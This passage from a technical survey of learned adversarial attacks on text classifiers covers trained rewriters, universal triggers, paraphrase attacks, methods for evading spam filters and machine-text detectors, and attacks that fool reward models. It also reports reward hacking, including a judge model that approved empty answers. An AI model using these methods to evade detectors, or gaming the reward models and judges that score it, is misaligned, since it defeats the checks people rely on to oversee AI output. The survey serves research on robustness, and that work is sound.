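| RL-ATTACK, trained | 2.03% | 13 | 0.90% | 15 | 0.80% | 16 |
| RL-ATTACK, untrained | 5.73% | 18 | 3.00% | 14 | 2.10% | 32 |
| TextFooler | 4.00% | 60 | 9.60% | 78 | 8.30% | 86 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 5.73% | 16 | 7.90% | 19 | 7.00% | 24 |

The attack gets much of its strength without training. If a victim starts at 85% accuracy on MNLI matched, the untrained attack removes 82 percentage points and training removes about two more. The untrained attack already beats both older attacks on the two MNLI sets. Training still eliminates 62 to 70% of the correct answers that survive the untrained attack. It halved the number of queries on MNLI mismatched but raised it slightly on MNLI matched.

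Training also raised the average similarity to the original text, from 0.58–0.63 to 0.65–0.73, and lowered the share of changed tokens. This was not because the reward favoured similar texts. Chen and colleagues define a more general reward,

r = α · (fall in probability) + (1 − α) · (similarity),

but they set α to 1, which removes the second term. They found no setting that worked notably better. The trained attack probably stays closer to the original because it needs fewer replacements to change the label.

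Without the similarity term, nothing in training discourages a replacement that changes the correct label. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "A man is playing an instrument". If the attack changes "an instrument" to "a piano", an accurate victim will stop predicting entailment, and the attack will earn a high reward even though the victim's new answer is correct. Chen and colleagues don't report human labels for the altered pairs, so we don't know how many are real adversarial examples. They acknowledge that the attack has no grammaticality constraint, so it can produce a word like "peopleg".

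The query counts leave out the queries made during training. Chen and colleagues consider these a minor concern because the attacker can train against a model that takes little compute to run on its own machine. That is true of the BERT models they attack, but an attacker who pays for each answer would need to count the training queries too.

### Adding the same words to every text

A universal trigger is the extreme case of learning across texts, because the attack doesn't depend on the input. The attacker finds one short string during training and puts it in front of every text. The string is all the attack has learned, so anyone who has it can use it without a model, a search or any queries.

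Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger t that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong label ỹ:

t* = argmin E_x[L(ỹ, f(t; x))]

The notation f(t; x) means the victim's output for the trigger followed by the text, and E_x is the average over texts. The search needs white-box access and extends HotFlip's estimate from letters in one text to tokens in front of many:

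1. Start with a trigger such as "the the the" and put it in front of a batch of texts that all have the same label.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each trigger token, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position, find the tokens e′ with the lowest value of (e′ − e) · ∇L, where e and e′ are the embeddings of the current and the new token. This estimates how much each swap would change the loss.
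4. Use beam search to choose a good combination, then repeat with a new batch.

Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their triggers, since adding "amazing" to a negative review might change its meaning. Against an LSTM trained on film reviews, the search found "zoning tapping fiennes", which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky", which lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. On positive reviews, it was 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

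In the inference task, putting the single word "nobody" in front of the hypothesis lowered one classifier's accuracy on SNLI's entailment pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. With the same trigger, another classifier labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The classifiers had learned to associate words such as "nobody" with contradiction because those words are common in SNLI's contradiction pairs. That also helps explain why accuracy on actual contradiction pairs fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

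A reader might also take "nobody" as a negation, which would make "entailment" the wrong label. "Championship" is better evidence of a model error, because it lowered accuracy on the entailment pairs to below 1% without negating anything. But Wallace and colleagues measured success by the original labels and left open how a reader would interpret a hypothesis that begins with a stray word.

The 2019 method does little against more recent models. In *Endogenous Preferences as Vulnerability Signals*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran it on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all released in 2024. The average score across nine benchmarks rose by 0.4 percentage points. Fixed strings can still work, however. Strings chosen by a different method lowered the average score by 40.2 points on the same models.

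### Making triggers readable

"Zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to notice because its words appear on average 14 times in the film-review training data, compared with 6,700 times for the words of an ordinary review. To make the trigger harder to notice, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, had a text generator write it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* has the same aim.

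Their generator turns a list of random numbers, n, into a phrase. The attack puts the phrase in front of a batch of texts, measures the victim's loss and changes n to increase it:

n ← Π[n + η ∇L]

Here η is the step size. The operation Π pulls n back whenever it moves more than a distance of 10 from its starting point, because numbers too far from the usual range produce nonsense. As with Zhao and colleagues' search between sentences, small changes in the numbers lead to new wording, but this search uses the victim's gradients and doesn't have to be repeated for each text. Song and colleagues ran it from 256 starting points and chose a final trigger by weighing the victim's accuracy against a language model's fluency score.

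With eight-word triggers, the results on film reviews were as follows:

| Reviews | No trigger | Readable trigger | Trigger from the 2019 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| Negative | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% |

The readable trigger for positive reviews was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", which is closer to English than the older triggers but still an odd way to begin a review. When Song and colleagues asked people whether individual texts seemed natural, 44% of the answers were yes for texts with readable triggers, compared with 23% for texts with the older triggers and 83% for unaltered texts. However, the readable triggers lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points less than the older ones did.

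Both methods need the victim's gradients. *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that needs only the victim's probabilities. The attack was designed to find a single hypothesis that an inference classifier would judge to follow from any first sentence. The victim was a RoBERTa classifier popular in 2021. A small generator writes the hypothesis one token at a time without seeing the first sentence. Its reward combines the victim's probability of entailment with a fluency score and a penalty for repetition.

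The reward arrives only when the sentence is complete, and an untrained generator writes mostly gibberish that earns nothing. Policy gradient is a poor way to start from scratch because it learns only from the generator's own outputs. Soft Q-learning can also learn from sentences that people wrote, here the hypotheses in the training data. For every unfinished sentence s, the generator has a value V(s), which summarises the rewards of all the ways to finish it. If we leave out discounting, training aims for

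log π(ending|s) = r − V(s)

where r is the reward for the finished sentence. Endings with higher rewards become more probable, and every position in every training sentence provides something to learn from. If the generator met this condition exactly, it would write each sentence with a probability proportional to exp(r).

Guo and colleagues' best hypothesis was "the person saint-pierre-et-saint-paul is saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", which the victim classified as following from 97.40% of the first sentences in the test set. A generator trained first to imitate the data and then by policy gradient produced "it 's .", which reached 90.48%. Guo and colleagues' hypothesis is a complete sentence, but it's a doubtful adversarial example. It replaces the whole original hypothesis, so there is no original label to preserve. Its literal meaning is also that something is itself, which is true regardless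 of the first sentence, so "entailment" is arguably correct.

### Learning a small push for each word

A trigger is the same for every text. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, train a network that makes different changes to each text in a single pass, without a search:

1. An encoder takes in the text and produces the mean and spread of a probability distribution. The attack draws a short list of numbers z from it. This is the latent variable, so called because it appears in neither the input nor the output.
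2. A decoder turns z into one vector δ_i for each word.
3. The attack adds δ_i to the embedding of word i and takes the nearest word in the vocabulary. If the push is too small to reach another word, the original stays.

The training loss is positive as long as the victim gives the correct label the highest score:

L = max(s(x′, y) − max_{k≠y} s(x′, k), 0)

Here s(x′, k) is the victim's score for label k. Two other terms limit the size of the pushes and keep the distribution of z from shrinking to one point. Training computes gradients through the victim, so it requires white-box access.

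The third step would block these gradients, so during training Bose and colleagues replace the nearest word with an average of all the word embeddings, weighted toward the closest ones. Without this, the network trains on vectors that fall between words and then fails when its output has to be real words.

The attack targeted an LSTM trained on IMDB film reviews and could change at most 15% of the words. It succeeded on 71% of the reviews it had trained on and 61% of new ones. Without the weighted average, the rates were 9% and 20%. In another study, two gradient-based attacks that start over on each text reached 32% and 36%.

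Since z is random, the attacker can draw again when the first attempt fails. Bose and colleagues report that up to 100 new draws improved the IMDB result by 60% in absolute terms. This may refer only to the reviews on which the first draw failed, since adding 60 percentage points to 61% would exceed 100%. They also limited the number of changed words but didn't ask readers to label the results, and the nearest word in an ordinary embedding can be an antonym.

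### New texts, new victims and new datasets

The evidence is strongest for new texts from the same dataset. Bose and colleagues directly measured a loss of 10 percentage points. RL-ATTACK was tested on pairs it had not trained on, and Wallace and colleagues found their triggers on one set of texts and tested them on another. MNLI mismatched is a slightly harder test for RL-ATTACK because its sentences come from genres missing from the training set. Accuracy after the attack was no higher there than on the matched set, but the untrained attack also did a little better on mismatched pairs, so those pairs may be easier to attack.

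Results for new victims vary more. Wallace and colleagues built their inference triggers with two classifiers and held back a third, which used a different kind of word embedding. Each of the five best triggers cut the third classifier's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.9% to about 1% or less. All three classifiers had trained on SNLI and could have learned the same shortcut, which would help explain the drop. Zang and colleagues also took a policy trained on BERT and used it against other victims, but it kept learning from queries to each one, so their experiment doesn't show how much of its success came from the earlier training.

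Song and colleagues tested their triggers on new victim models and on new datasets separately. The table shows by how many percentage points the readable triggers lowered accuracy when transferred.

| Trigger made for | Tested on | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | BERT | 14 | 51 |
| BERT | LSTM | 41 | 25 |
| SST film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 29 | 18 |
| IMDB film reviews | SST film reviews | 34 | 30 |

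In the first two rows, the dataset stays the same. In the last two, the LSTM design is the same but a separate copy is trained on each dataset, so both the victim model and the texts change. The last two rows are also an easy test of transfer to a new dataset, because both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels. A trigger for film reviews might not affect a news-topic classifier, which has different labels and probably different shortcuts.

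Wu and colleagues, who study attacks on chat models, also refer to transfer across inputs and across tasks, but they measure the two together by reusing one fixed string per model on nine benchmarks.

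## How is a sentence writer trained to fool a classifier?

A learned attack can rewrite each text completely, whereas universal triggers add the same words to every text and RL-ATTACK replaces a few tokens in each. The attacker starts with a model that already copies or paraphrases sentences, has it rewrite many texts, and submits the rewrites to the victim classifier. The attacker then adjusts the model to raise the probability of the rewrites that fooled the classifier. After training, the model rewrites new texts without any search.

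### Why the training is difficult

Gradients from the victim's loss can't pass back through a choice of words, so most of these attacks use policy-gradient training, with one reward for the finished sentence. That reward has to guide three replacements in RL-ATTACK, but a sentence writer has to learn every word choice from it, and needs many samples to learn which words helped. If hardly any of its early sentences fool the victim, the writer has very little to learn from.

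The reward also has to capture what the attacker wants, which is harder than it sounds. In *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, Wong trained an encoder-decoder to rewrite spam so that a filter would accept it. The victim was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each word and ignores word order. It classified 96% of the validation messages correctly. The writer started out as an autoencoder, a model trained to reproduce its input, and an unchanged copy of the autoencoder acted as a "judge" of similarity. The reward was

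r = λ · P(not spam|x′) + (1 − λ) · cos(J(x), J(x′))

where J(x) is the judge's vector for text x. Wong tried values of λ from 0.5 to 0.95.

A weighted sum can reward bad rewrites because a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. If λ = 0.8, a faithful rewrite with a similarity of 0.95 that the filter still rates 99% likely to be spam earns 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 0.20. A string of unrelated office words with a similarity of only 0.1 earns 0.82 if the filter rates it 0% likely to be spam, so training will favour the office words.

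In Wong's experiments, some early rewrites were sensible, and the writer learned to drop words that the filter associates with spam, such as "mail" and "prize". These changes often greatly increased the probability of "not spam", but it had started out tiny. In one message it rose ten-thousandfold and was still below one in a billion. In the examples from the main experiment, no message that the filter had caught got past it after rewriting.

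With more training, some outputs turned into lists such as "consulting hourahead calculation terminated agenda ebiz". These words are common in legitimate emails from Enron, the energy company whose mail makes up the dataset. Wong calls this reward hacking, earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In every experiment, the writer began repeating a few meaningless tokens within one to four passes through the training texts. Because of this, Wong reports examples instead of a success rate.

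Wong also tried training the writer on only the 171 spam messages that the filter classified with the least confidence, since small changes should affect these more. One rewrite raised the filter's probability of "not spam" from 0.008 to 0.984, but it contained the phrase "president - president president ceo". The writer still collapsed after several passes through these messages.

### AEG writes words and letters

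Vijayaraghavan and Roy had more success two years later with an attack called AEG. One likely reason is that their model could already make useful changes before they trained it against the victim classifier. They first trained it on 5 million pairs of paraphrases, adding typos to up to 10% of the words. Reinforcement learning then only had to increase how often the model made changes that helped fool the classifier.

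AEG has two decoders, one for words and one for letters, and works like this:

1. The encoder reads the text as both words and letters and produces a summary vector. Vijayaraghavan and Roy train the summary to predict the victim's output, so it gives most weight to the words that matter to the victim.
2. At each step, the word decoder combines the summary with the relevant part of the input and with what it has written so far. The result is a "perturbation vector", which signals whether this is a good place for a change.
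3. The word decoder chooses a word from its vocabulary or marks the word as unknown.
4. The character decoder spells the word, with or without a mistake. This lets AEG write "gud", which its vocabulary may not contain.

The reward has three parts:

r = R_A + 0.5 R_S + 0.25 R_L

R_A is one minus the victim's probability for the correct label. Separate neural networks compute R_S, which measures similarity of meaning, and R_L, which measures similarity of spelling. Suppose these two scores run from 0 to 1 and the victim gives the original a 98% probability of being positive, the correct label. An exact copy scores 0.02 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.77, nonsense that completely fools the victim scores 1.0, and a close paraphrase that fools the victim might score 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.2 = 1.55. The reward is higher for nonsense than for an exact copy, but highest for a good paraphrase, which the pretrained model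 can already write. When Vijayaraghavan and Roy put nearly all the weight on R_A, the output began to drift from the original, but not completely, which they attribute to the pretraining.

None of the three parts should normally be negative, so a simple policy gradient would make almost every sampled sentence more likely, including poor ones. AEG instead uses self-critical training, which compares the model's output with its own usual behaviour. For each text, the model writes one version y′ by sampling and another ŷ by always taking the most probable next word. The loss is

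−(r(y′) − r(ŷ)) · log p(y′|x)

If the sampled version earns 1.30 and the usual one 1.10, the difference is 0.20 and the sampled version becomes more likely. If it earns only 0.90, it becomes less likely. (The formula printed in the paper has ŷ inside the logarithm, which is probably a slip, since the accompanying description matches the standard method.)

Vijayaraghavan and Roy attacked two convolutional networks, one that reads words and one that reads letters. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy.

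| Attack | Film reviews (word-based victim) | News topics (letter-based victim) |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 2.46% | 9.64% |
| Back-translation through German | 25.38% | 22.45% |
| AEG before reinforcement learning | 38.05% | 33.58% |
| DeepWordBug | 68.73% | 65.80% |
| AEG without the perturbation vector | 71.45% | 65.91% |
| AEG with a letter decoder only | 73.5% | 68.64% |
| AEG | 79.43% | 72.16% |

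On the film reviews, AEG's pretrained model lowered the victim's accuracy from about 90% to 56%, and reinforcement learning against the victim lowered it further to 18.5%. Reinforcement learning accounted for more than half of the total fall, whereas RL-ATTACK was already strong without it. The perturbation vector and the word decoder each added between 4 and 8 percentage points to the relative fall in accuracy. Without the perturbation vector, AEG did about as well on the news texts as DeepWordBug, which needs no training.

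It is less clear why the full AEG attack beats DeepWordBug. Vijayaraghavan and Roy don't report how much of each text the two attacks changed, so AEG may make more effective changes or simply more of them.

In the human check, 94.6% of the labels matched the originals, but the workers also saw the original review, which may have influenced the label they chose for the altered one. They rated the similarity of the two versions at 1.9 on average, on a scale from 0 ("very different") to 3 ("very similar"), so many of the changes must have been noticeable.

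### A reward that falls to zero

Instead of adding similarity to the reward, Roth and colleagues make it a condition for earning any reward at all. They start with a paraphrase model based on T5, an encoder-decoder from Google. Let V be the fall in the victim's probability for the correct label. The reward for a paraphrase is

r = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V))

δ is 1 if the paraphrase meets every constraint and 0 if it breaks any. The constraints cover contradiction, similarity, grammar, length and certain contrast words. A nonsensical sentence that fails the grammar check gets no reward, however well it fools the victim classifier. An exact copy of the original also gets no reward, because V is 0.

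Two further terms turn this into the number that training uses:

R = r − b(x) − 0.4 · D

The baseline b(x) is the average reward of the 48 paraphrases that the model wrote for the same text at its last evaluation. Training makes a paraphrase more likely only if its reward is above this baseline, which is higher for texts that are easy to attack.

D penalizes the trained model π for drifting from the original paraphrase model ρ. It is the difference between the new sentence's log probabilities under the two models, log π(x′|x) − log ρ(x′|x), divided by the number of tokens. Averaged over many outputs, this is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty grows if the trained model often writes sentences that the original would almost never write.

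Suppose the victim's probability for the correct label falls from 0.94 to 0.74, and the paraphrase meets all the constraints. Then V = 0.20 and r = 35 × 0.20 = 7.0. Let the baseline be 4.5. Suppose also that the average log-probability per token is −0.9 under the trained model and −2.4 under the original, so D is 1.5. The result is

R = 7.0 − 4.5 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.9

Because R is positive, training makes the model more likely to write this paraphrase. If the paraphrase had contradicted the original, r would have been 0 and R −5.1, so training would have made the model much less likely to write it.

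The reward reaches its cap of 10 when V is 10/35, or about 0.29. In this example, the paraphrase would earn the full reward once the probability fell to 0.65, although the victim would still give the correct label if there were only two classes. The reward therefore encourages pushing the victim towards an error but adds nothing for causing one. For RL-ATTACK, Chen and colleagues describe a variant that multiplies the fall in probability by the victim's original confidence, so the same fall earns more when that confidence was higher. Their default uses the fall alone.

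### What training added

Roth and colleagues attacked two classifiers, one for film reviews and one for financial news, both smaller models related to BERT. They used only texts of up to 32 tokens, which left 359 test texts for the first classifier and 159 for the second.

They compared four ways of generating the 48 candidates for each text from the same model. Sampling draws each word at random, weighted by its probability. Beam search keeps the 48 most probable partial sentences at every step. The other two methods split the 48 beams into groups and penalise a group for repeating text from the others. The low-diversity version uses six groups and the high-diversity version uses 48. The table gives two trained figures, one for training with less random sampling and one for training with more.

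| Method | Untrained: film reviews | Untrained: financial news | Trained: film reviews | Trained: financial news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 14.5% | 11.3% | 85.5%, 85.5% | 82.4%, 88.1% |
| Sampling | 30.6% | 20.8% | 41.8%, 46.8% | 72.3%, 83.6% |
| Low-diversity beams | 20.6% | 13.2% | 43.2%, 57.7% | 79.3%, 79.9% |
| High-diversity beams | 24.5% | 21.4% | 66.0%, 37.3% | 76.1%, 77.4% |

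Training helped in every case. Beam search was the worst method for the untrained model and the best for the trained one, probably because it produces many slight variations of the most probable sentence. Before training, that sentence is close to the original, so the 48 variations are harmless near-copies. The trained model's most probable sentence contains a change that often fools the classifier, and beam search gives the attacker 48 versions of that change.

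Roth and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, and these figures come from the run that did best on the validation texts. The runs differed considerably. One sentence in their paper gives the top rates as 61.9% and 82.0%, but the tables give 85.5% and 88.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A second experiment tested the attack on classifiers that sort questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person or a place. Training raised the average success rate over three runs from 42.2% to 95.8% against BERT, and from 47.4% to 97.9% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Because these figures are averages, they are a better guide to typical results than those from the first experiment.

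Some of these successful attacks change the sentence's meaning. One of the three that Roth and colleagues print replaces "Where does one find Rider College?" with "How does one find Rider College?" The victim classifier wrongly labelled the new question as a request for an abbreviation. But the new question could be a request for directions rather than a location, so the original label may also be wrong.

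### Loopholes in the constraints

A constraint that is itself a neural network can make mistakes, and a trained writer tends to find them. During development, the model learned to start or end reviews with words such as "however" and "nonetheless". These words made the victim classifier rate a sentence as less one-sided, whatever its true label, and the other constraints did not reject them. Roth and colleagues then banned such contrast words at the start or end of a paraphrase, unless the original has them there too. They also added the length rule because the model had been writing very short sentences.

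After the ban, the model used the same tactic with different words. In one test-set review, a film "suffers from unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". The paper prints eight candidates that the finished model wrote for this review using beam search. Seven end with "but there is something", and the eighth ends with "but there is some". The new ending works much like "nonetheless". Roth and colleagues note that the model inserts the same phrases into many texts, and they compare these phrases to universal triggers. Although the model writes every word of the output, part of what it has learned is a fixed string.

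Roth and colleagues also list other behaviours from training, including repeated phrases, phone numbers, a switch into French halfway through a sentence and strange Unicode characters. Some of these change the meaning, as when "fails to hit" became "fails to fail to hit", which reverses the verdict. The researchers allowed these other behaviours as long as the output passed the constraints. They argue that the reward can still work if such exploits remain limited.

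A human check suggests that changes to the correct label weren't rare. Three of the researchers labelled altered versions of 41 financial news texts without knowing which attack had produced them. They judged that the original label still applied in 59% of the trained model's successes, compared with 50% for the strongest word-editing attack in the study and 100% for the untrained paraphraser.

The trained model still produces more valid adversarial examples overall. With the low-diversity method used in this check, training raised the success rate on financial news from 13% to about 79%. If only 59% of those successes are valid, the rate is about 47%, more than three times the untrained model's 13%. This estimate is rough because a text can have several successful candidates, and only some of them may be valid.

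### Rewarding mutual implication

Kassem and Saad trained their attack, TPRL, to make larger changes to the sentence. They began with about 560,000 pairs of paraphrases and removed pairs whose sentences shared too many words, had too similar a word order, or differed too much in meaning. They then trained FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that follows instructions, on the remaining 96,073 pairs. The resulting paraphraser both reorders the words in a sentence and replaces some of them. After training against a victim classifier, it turned "william shatner as a pompous professor is the sole bright spot" into "the only bright spot of the movie is william shatner in a pompous professor".

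The reward gives equal weight to the victim's error and to mutual implication (MI):

r = 0.5 · (1 − p(y|x′)) + 0.5 · MI(x, x′)

MI is the average of an inference model's estimates of two probabilities, that the original implies the paraphrase and that the paraphrase implies the original. It can catch lost details. "The film is long and dull" implies "the film is dull", but not the reverse, so dropping "long" lowers the score.

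Because the reward is a sum, it has the same weakness as Wong's. A perfect paraphrase that the victim still classifies correctly with full confidence scores 0.5, and so does an unrelated sentence that it misclassifies with full confidence. TPRL has three safeguards against this. The model writes ten versions of each text, and a separate tool picks the most fluent and faithful one before the reward is computed. A penalty keeps the model close to the original paraphraser, much as in Roth and colleagues' attack. After training, a filter discards any text with an MI score below 0.5.

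Kassem and Saad use a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the model can move in one update. PPO takes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability before the update, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, for example, training stops encouraging a rewarded token once it is about 20% more likely than before the update. Their variant also blocks very unlikely tokens during training. The writer still never learned a useful attack against the smaller BERT hate-speech classifier.

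The fairest comparison is with the same paraphraser before reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of altered texts that each victim classifier still labeled correctly, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Victim | Untrained paraphraser | TPRL |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64.4% | 34.8% |
| BERT-large | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.8% | 40.3% |
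| DeBERTa-v3-large | 63.4% | 34.7% |

Training lowered classifier accuracy by 23 to 50 percentage points, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the two columns may cover different texts. Kassem and Saad say the untrained paraphraser's output failed the MI filter on three of their five datasets, and they leave it out of most of the retraining experiments on those datasets.

In the small human check of TPRL, SCPN and style-transfer texts, annotators accepted as valid 72% of TPRL's 36 sentences, 51.5% of SCPN's 33 and 32.2% of style transfer's 31. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 56–84%, 35–67% and 19–50%, so TPRL's lead over style transfer is probably real, but its lead over SCPN could be chance. The check didn't include the untrained paraphraser, so it can't show how much the training reduced validity.

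It is also unclear what the annotators were judging. The main text says they decided whether the sentiment matched the original, but the instructions in the appendix ask whether two sentences have the same meaning, and count partly equivalent sentences as the same. A paraphrase that kept a review's description of the plot but lost the reviewer's opinion might be counted as having the same meaning even though its sentiment no longer matched.

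Kassem and Saad call the learned attack "universal", meaning that a writer trained against one classifier also works against others. As evidence, they added its output to another classifier's training data and measured that classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts. On film reviews, texts aimed at BERT-base raised BERT-large's accuracy from 91.4% to 92.1% but lowered RoBERTa-base's from 94.3% to 93.4%. On offensive tweets, they lowered RoBERTa-large's from 85.9% to 72.1%. These results measure how useful the texts are for training, not whether the attack transfers. Testing transfer would require submitting texts written for BERT-base directly to RoBERTa and counting the errors.

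### Writing without an original text

An attacker who wants to flood a website with misclassified reviews can generate them from scratch. Ren and colleagues trained a model that takes a requested label, such as "negative", and writes a new review. The review is valid if people give it the requested label, and the attack succeeds if the target classifier labels a valid negative review positive. There is no original to compare the review with, so limits on similarity or the share of changed words don't apply.

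The writer is a variational autoencoder. During training, its encoder turns each real review into a list of numbers z, and its decoder tries to reproduce the review from z and the label. The training also keeps the values of z close to a standard bell curve. Afterwards, the attacker can discard the encoder, draw a random z from the bell curve, choose a label and have the decoder write a review. The loss combines three goals:

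L = L_VAE + φ · L_adv + Σ L_disc

The first term rewards accurate reproduction and well-behaved values of z. The second rewards errors by the victim, weighted by φ. Training needs white-box access to the victim because of this second term, but the attacker makes no queries afterwards.

The third term comes from discriminators, networks trained to tell real reviews from generated ones. There is one for each label, and the writer is trained to fool them. The real reviews used to train the negative discriminator are all negative, so a generated text should pass as real more easily if it resembles a negative review.

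Ren and colleagues attacked a convolutional network and tested the effect of the discriminators:

| Dataset | Discriminators | Success | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Yes | 90.2% | 75% |
| Short film reviews | No | 94.1% | 15% |
| IMDB reviews | Yes | 93.9% | 73% |
| IMDB reviews | No | 94.3% | 12% |

Without the discriminators, the success rate is slightly higher, but the attack is almost useless. The easiest way to write a "positive" review that the victim classifies as negative is to use words such as "bad", but then that label is correct. The discriminators raised validity to about 75% and lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points. These validity figures come from a manual check of 100 texts per setting.

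The model can also rewrite an existing review. When it did, it succeeded on 87.1% of short reviews and 92.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with 85.1% and 90.5% for TextBugger. The rewrites aren't always fluent. It changed "I read the novel some years ago and I liked it a lot" to "I love the book some years ago and I loved it a lot". The rest of that review criticizes the film adaptation, so its label is negative, and the extra praise for the book helps to mislead the classifier.

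### Trained writers since 2025

More recent attacks use a similar method but replace these small models with large language models. *StealthRL* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to paraphrase machine-written text so that detectors no longer recognise it. The attacker sees only the detectors' confidence scores. Training updates a small set of added parameters using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several outputs for the same input and compares each one's reward with their average. This average has the same function as the baseline in Roth and colleagues' work.

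In this task, a paraphrase can lose the original meaning but can hardly change the correct label, because the paraphrase is also machine-written. StealthRL's evaluation also includes two detectors that were not used in training. This directly tests whether the attack transfers to other detectors, which TPRL's evaluation does not do.

Training can also happen after all the queries have been made. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, a language model writes several paraphrases of each exam question. A paraphrase scores well if it makes one target model fail while several reference models keep their answers. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the paraphrasing model to reproduce the highest-scoring paraphrases, while direct preference optimisation uses pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring paraphrases to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

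The reference models also help check that a paraphrase keeps the question's meaning. If a paraphrase changed the correct answer, the reference models would probably change their answers too, and the paraphrase would score badly. The check is weaker if the reference models share a mistake or ignore the part of the question that changed.

An attacker with access to a capable language model may not need to train anything. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), three language models rewrote truthful and deceptive statements so that a classifier would confuse the two. Each prompt included the previous attempts and the classifier's responses. This attack is search-based because the language models adapt to one statement at a time.

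Other trained writers attack reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The goal is an undeserved high score instead of a wrong label. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes a 2025 attack, Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write answers that the target scores highly and other reward models don't. The disagreement suggests that the high score is a mistake. The 2026 paper's own attack, TOMPA, doesn't have to produce language. It converts the tokens of an ordinary answer into different tokens and gives the resulting gibberish to the reward model. Wong's lists of office words failed because spam has to carry a message, but an attack on a reward model can succeed with meaningless text.

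The same thing can happen when nobody is trying to attack the scorer. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports an experiment in which one language model was trained on maths problems while another judged its answers. Over 500 training steps, the judge wrongly approved 216 answers, 200 of which were empty.

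## How many queries does each kind of attack need?

A learned attack uses few queries on each new text because the attacker has already made many during training. A search-based attack needs no training but uses more queries on every text. The number of texts the attacker has determines which attack uses fewer queries in total.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose that both attacks succeed equally often. The search uses q_s queries per text, and the learned attack uses q_l per text after T training queries. For N texts, the totals are N·q_s and T + N·q_l, so the learned attack is cheaper when

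N > T / (q_s − q_l)

On MNLI matched, Chen and colleagues counted 78 queries per text for TextFooler and 15 for RL-ATTACK, their trained attack. They don't say how many queries the training took. If it took 100,000, RL-ATTACK would use fewer queries in total after about 1,590 texts, since it saves 63 per text. For 500 texts, TextFooler would use 39,000 queries and RL-ATTACK 107,500. For 10,000 texts, the totals would be 780,000 and 250,000.

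The break-even point depends heavily on which search-based attack is used for comparison. BERT-ATTACK used 19 queries per text in the same test, which moves the break-even point to 25,000 texts. The untrained version of RL-ATTACK used 14, so compared with it, training never reduces the total number of queries, although it does raise the success rate.

The assumed 100,000 could easily be too low. Roth and colleagues trained their paraphraser on 2,972 film reviews. In each pass through the data, the model writes one paraphrase per review for the update, then 48 for each training review and each of 367 validation reviews to set the baseline and measure progress. That makes up to 2,972 + 48 × 3,339, or about 163,000 queries per pass, and about 16 million over the maximum of 100 passes. The real total was probably well below that, because training could stop early and a paraphrase that breaks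 a constraint gets no reward regardless of the victim model's output, so it doesn't need a query.

Testing different settings adds to the number of queries. Chen and colleagues used 16,776 prompts in one run to train RL-ATTACK to get harmful answers out of chat models. They compared 99 combinations of settings, and none was consistently best. If each combination needed its own run, the comparison took about 1.7 million altered prompts.

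### Unequal success rates and changing victims

An attack that fails on many texts wastes the queries it made on them. If q is the average number of queries per attacked text and p is the success rate, each success costs q/p queries. To get M successful examples, training pays when

M > T / (q_s/p_s − q_l/p_l)

TextFooler lowers the MNLI victim model's accuracy to 9.6%, and RL-ATTACK lowers it to 0.9%. If the model starts at 85%, their success rates are about 89% and 99%. Each success then takes 88 queries with TextFooler and 15 with RL-ATTACK, and RL-ATTACK breaks even after about 1,370 successful examples. Dividing these query counts by the share of successful examples that people still label as before would give the number of queries per valid example.

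This calculation treats texts as interchangeable. That suits a spammer, who can drop one message and send another, but not someone who needs one particular claim to get through. That person may accept almost any number of queries in exchange for a high success rate.

If the victim model changes and each update forces the attacker to retrain with R queries, the learned attack uses fewer queries overall only when the attacker targets more than R/(q_s − q_l) texts between updates. Suppose the victim changes monthly and the attacker targets 500 texts a month. At the earlier figures of 78 and 15 queries per text, the learned attack saves 31,500 queries a month before retraining. If retraining takes 100,000 queries, it uses more than the attack saves every month, so continuing for longer doesn't help. If retraining takes 20,000 queries, the learned attack needs only about 320 texts per update to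 make up for it.

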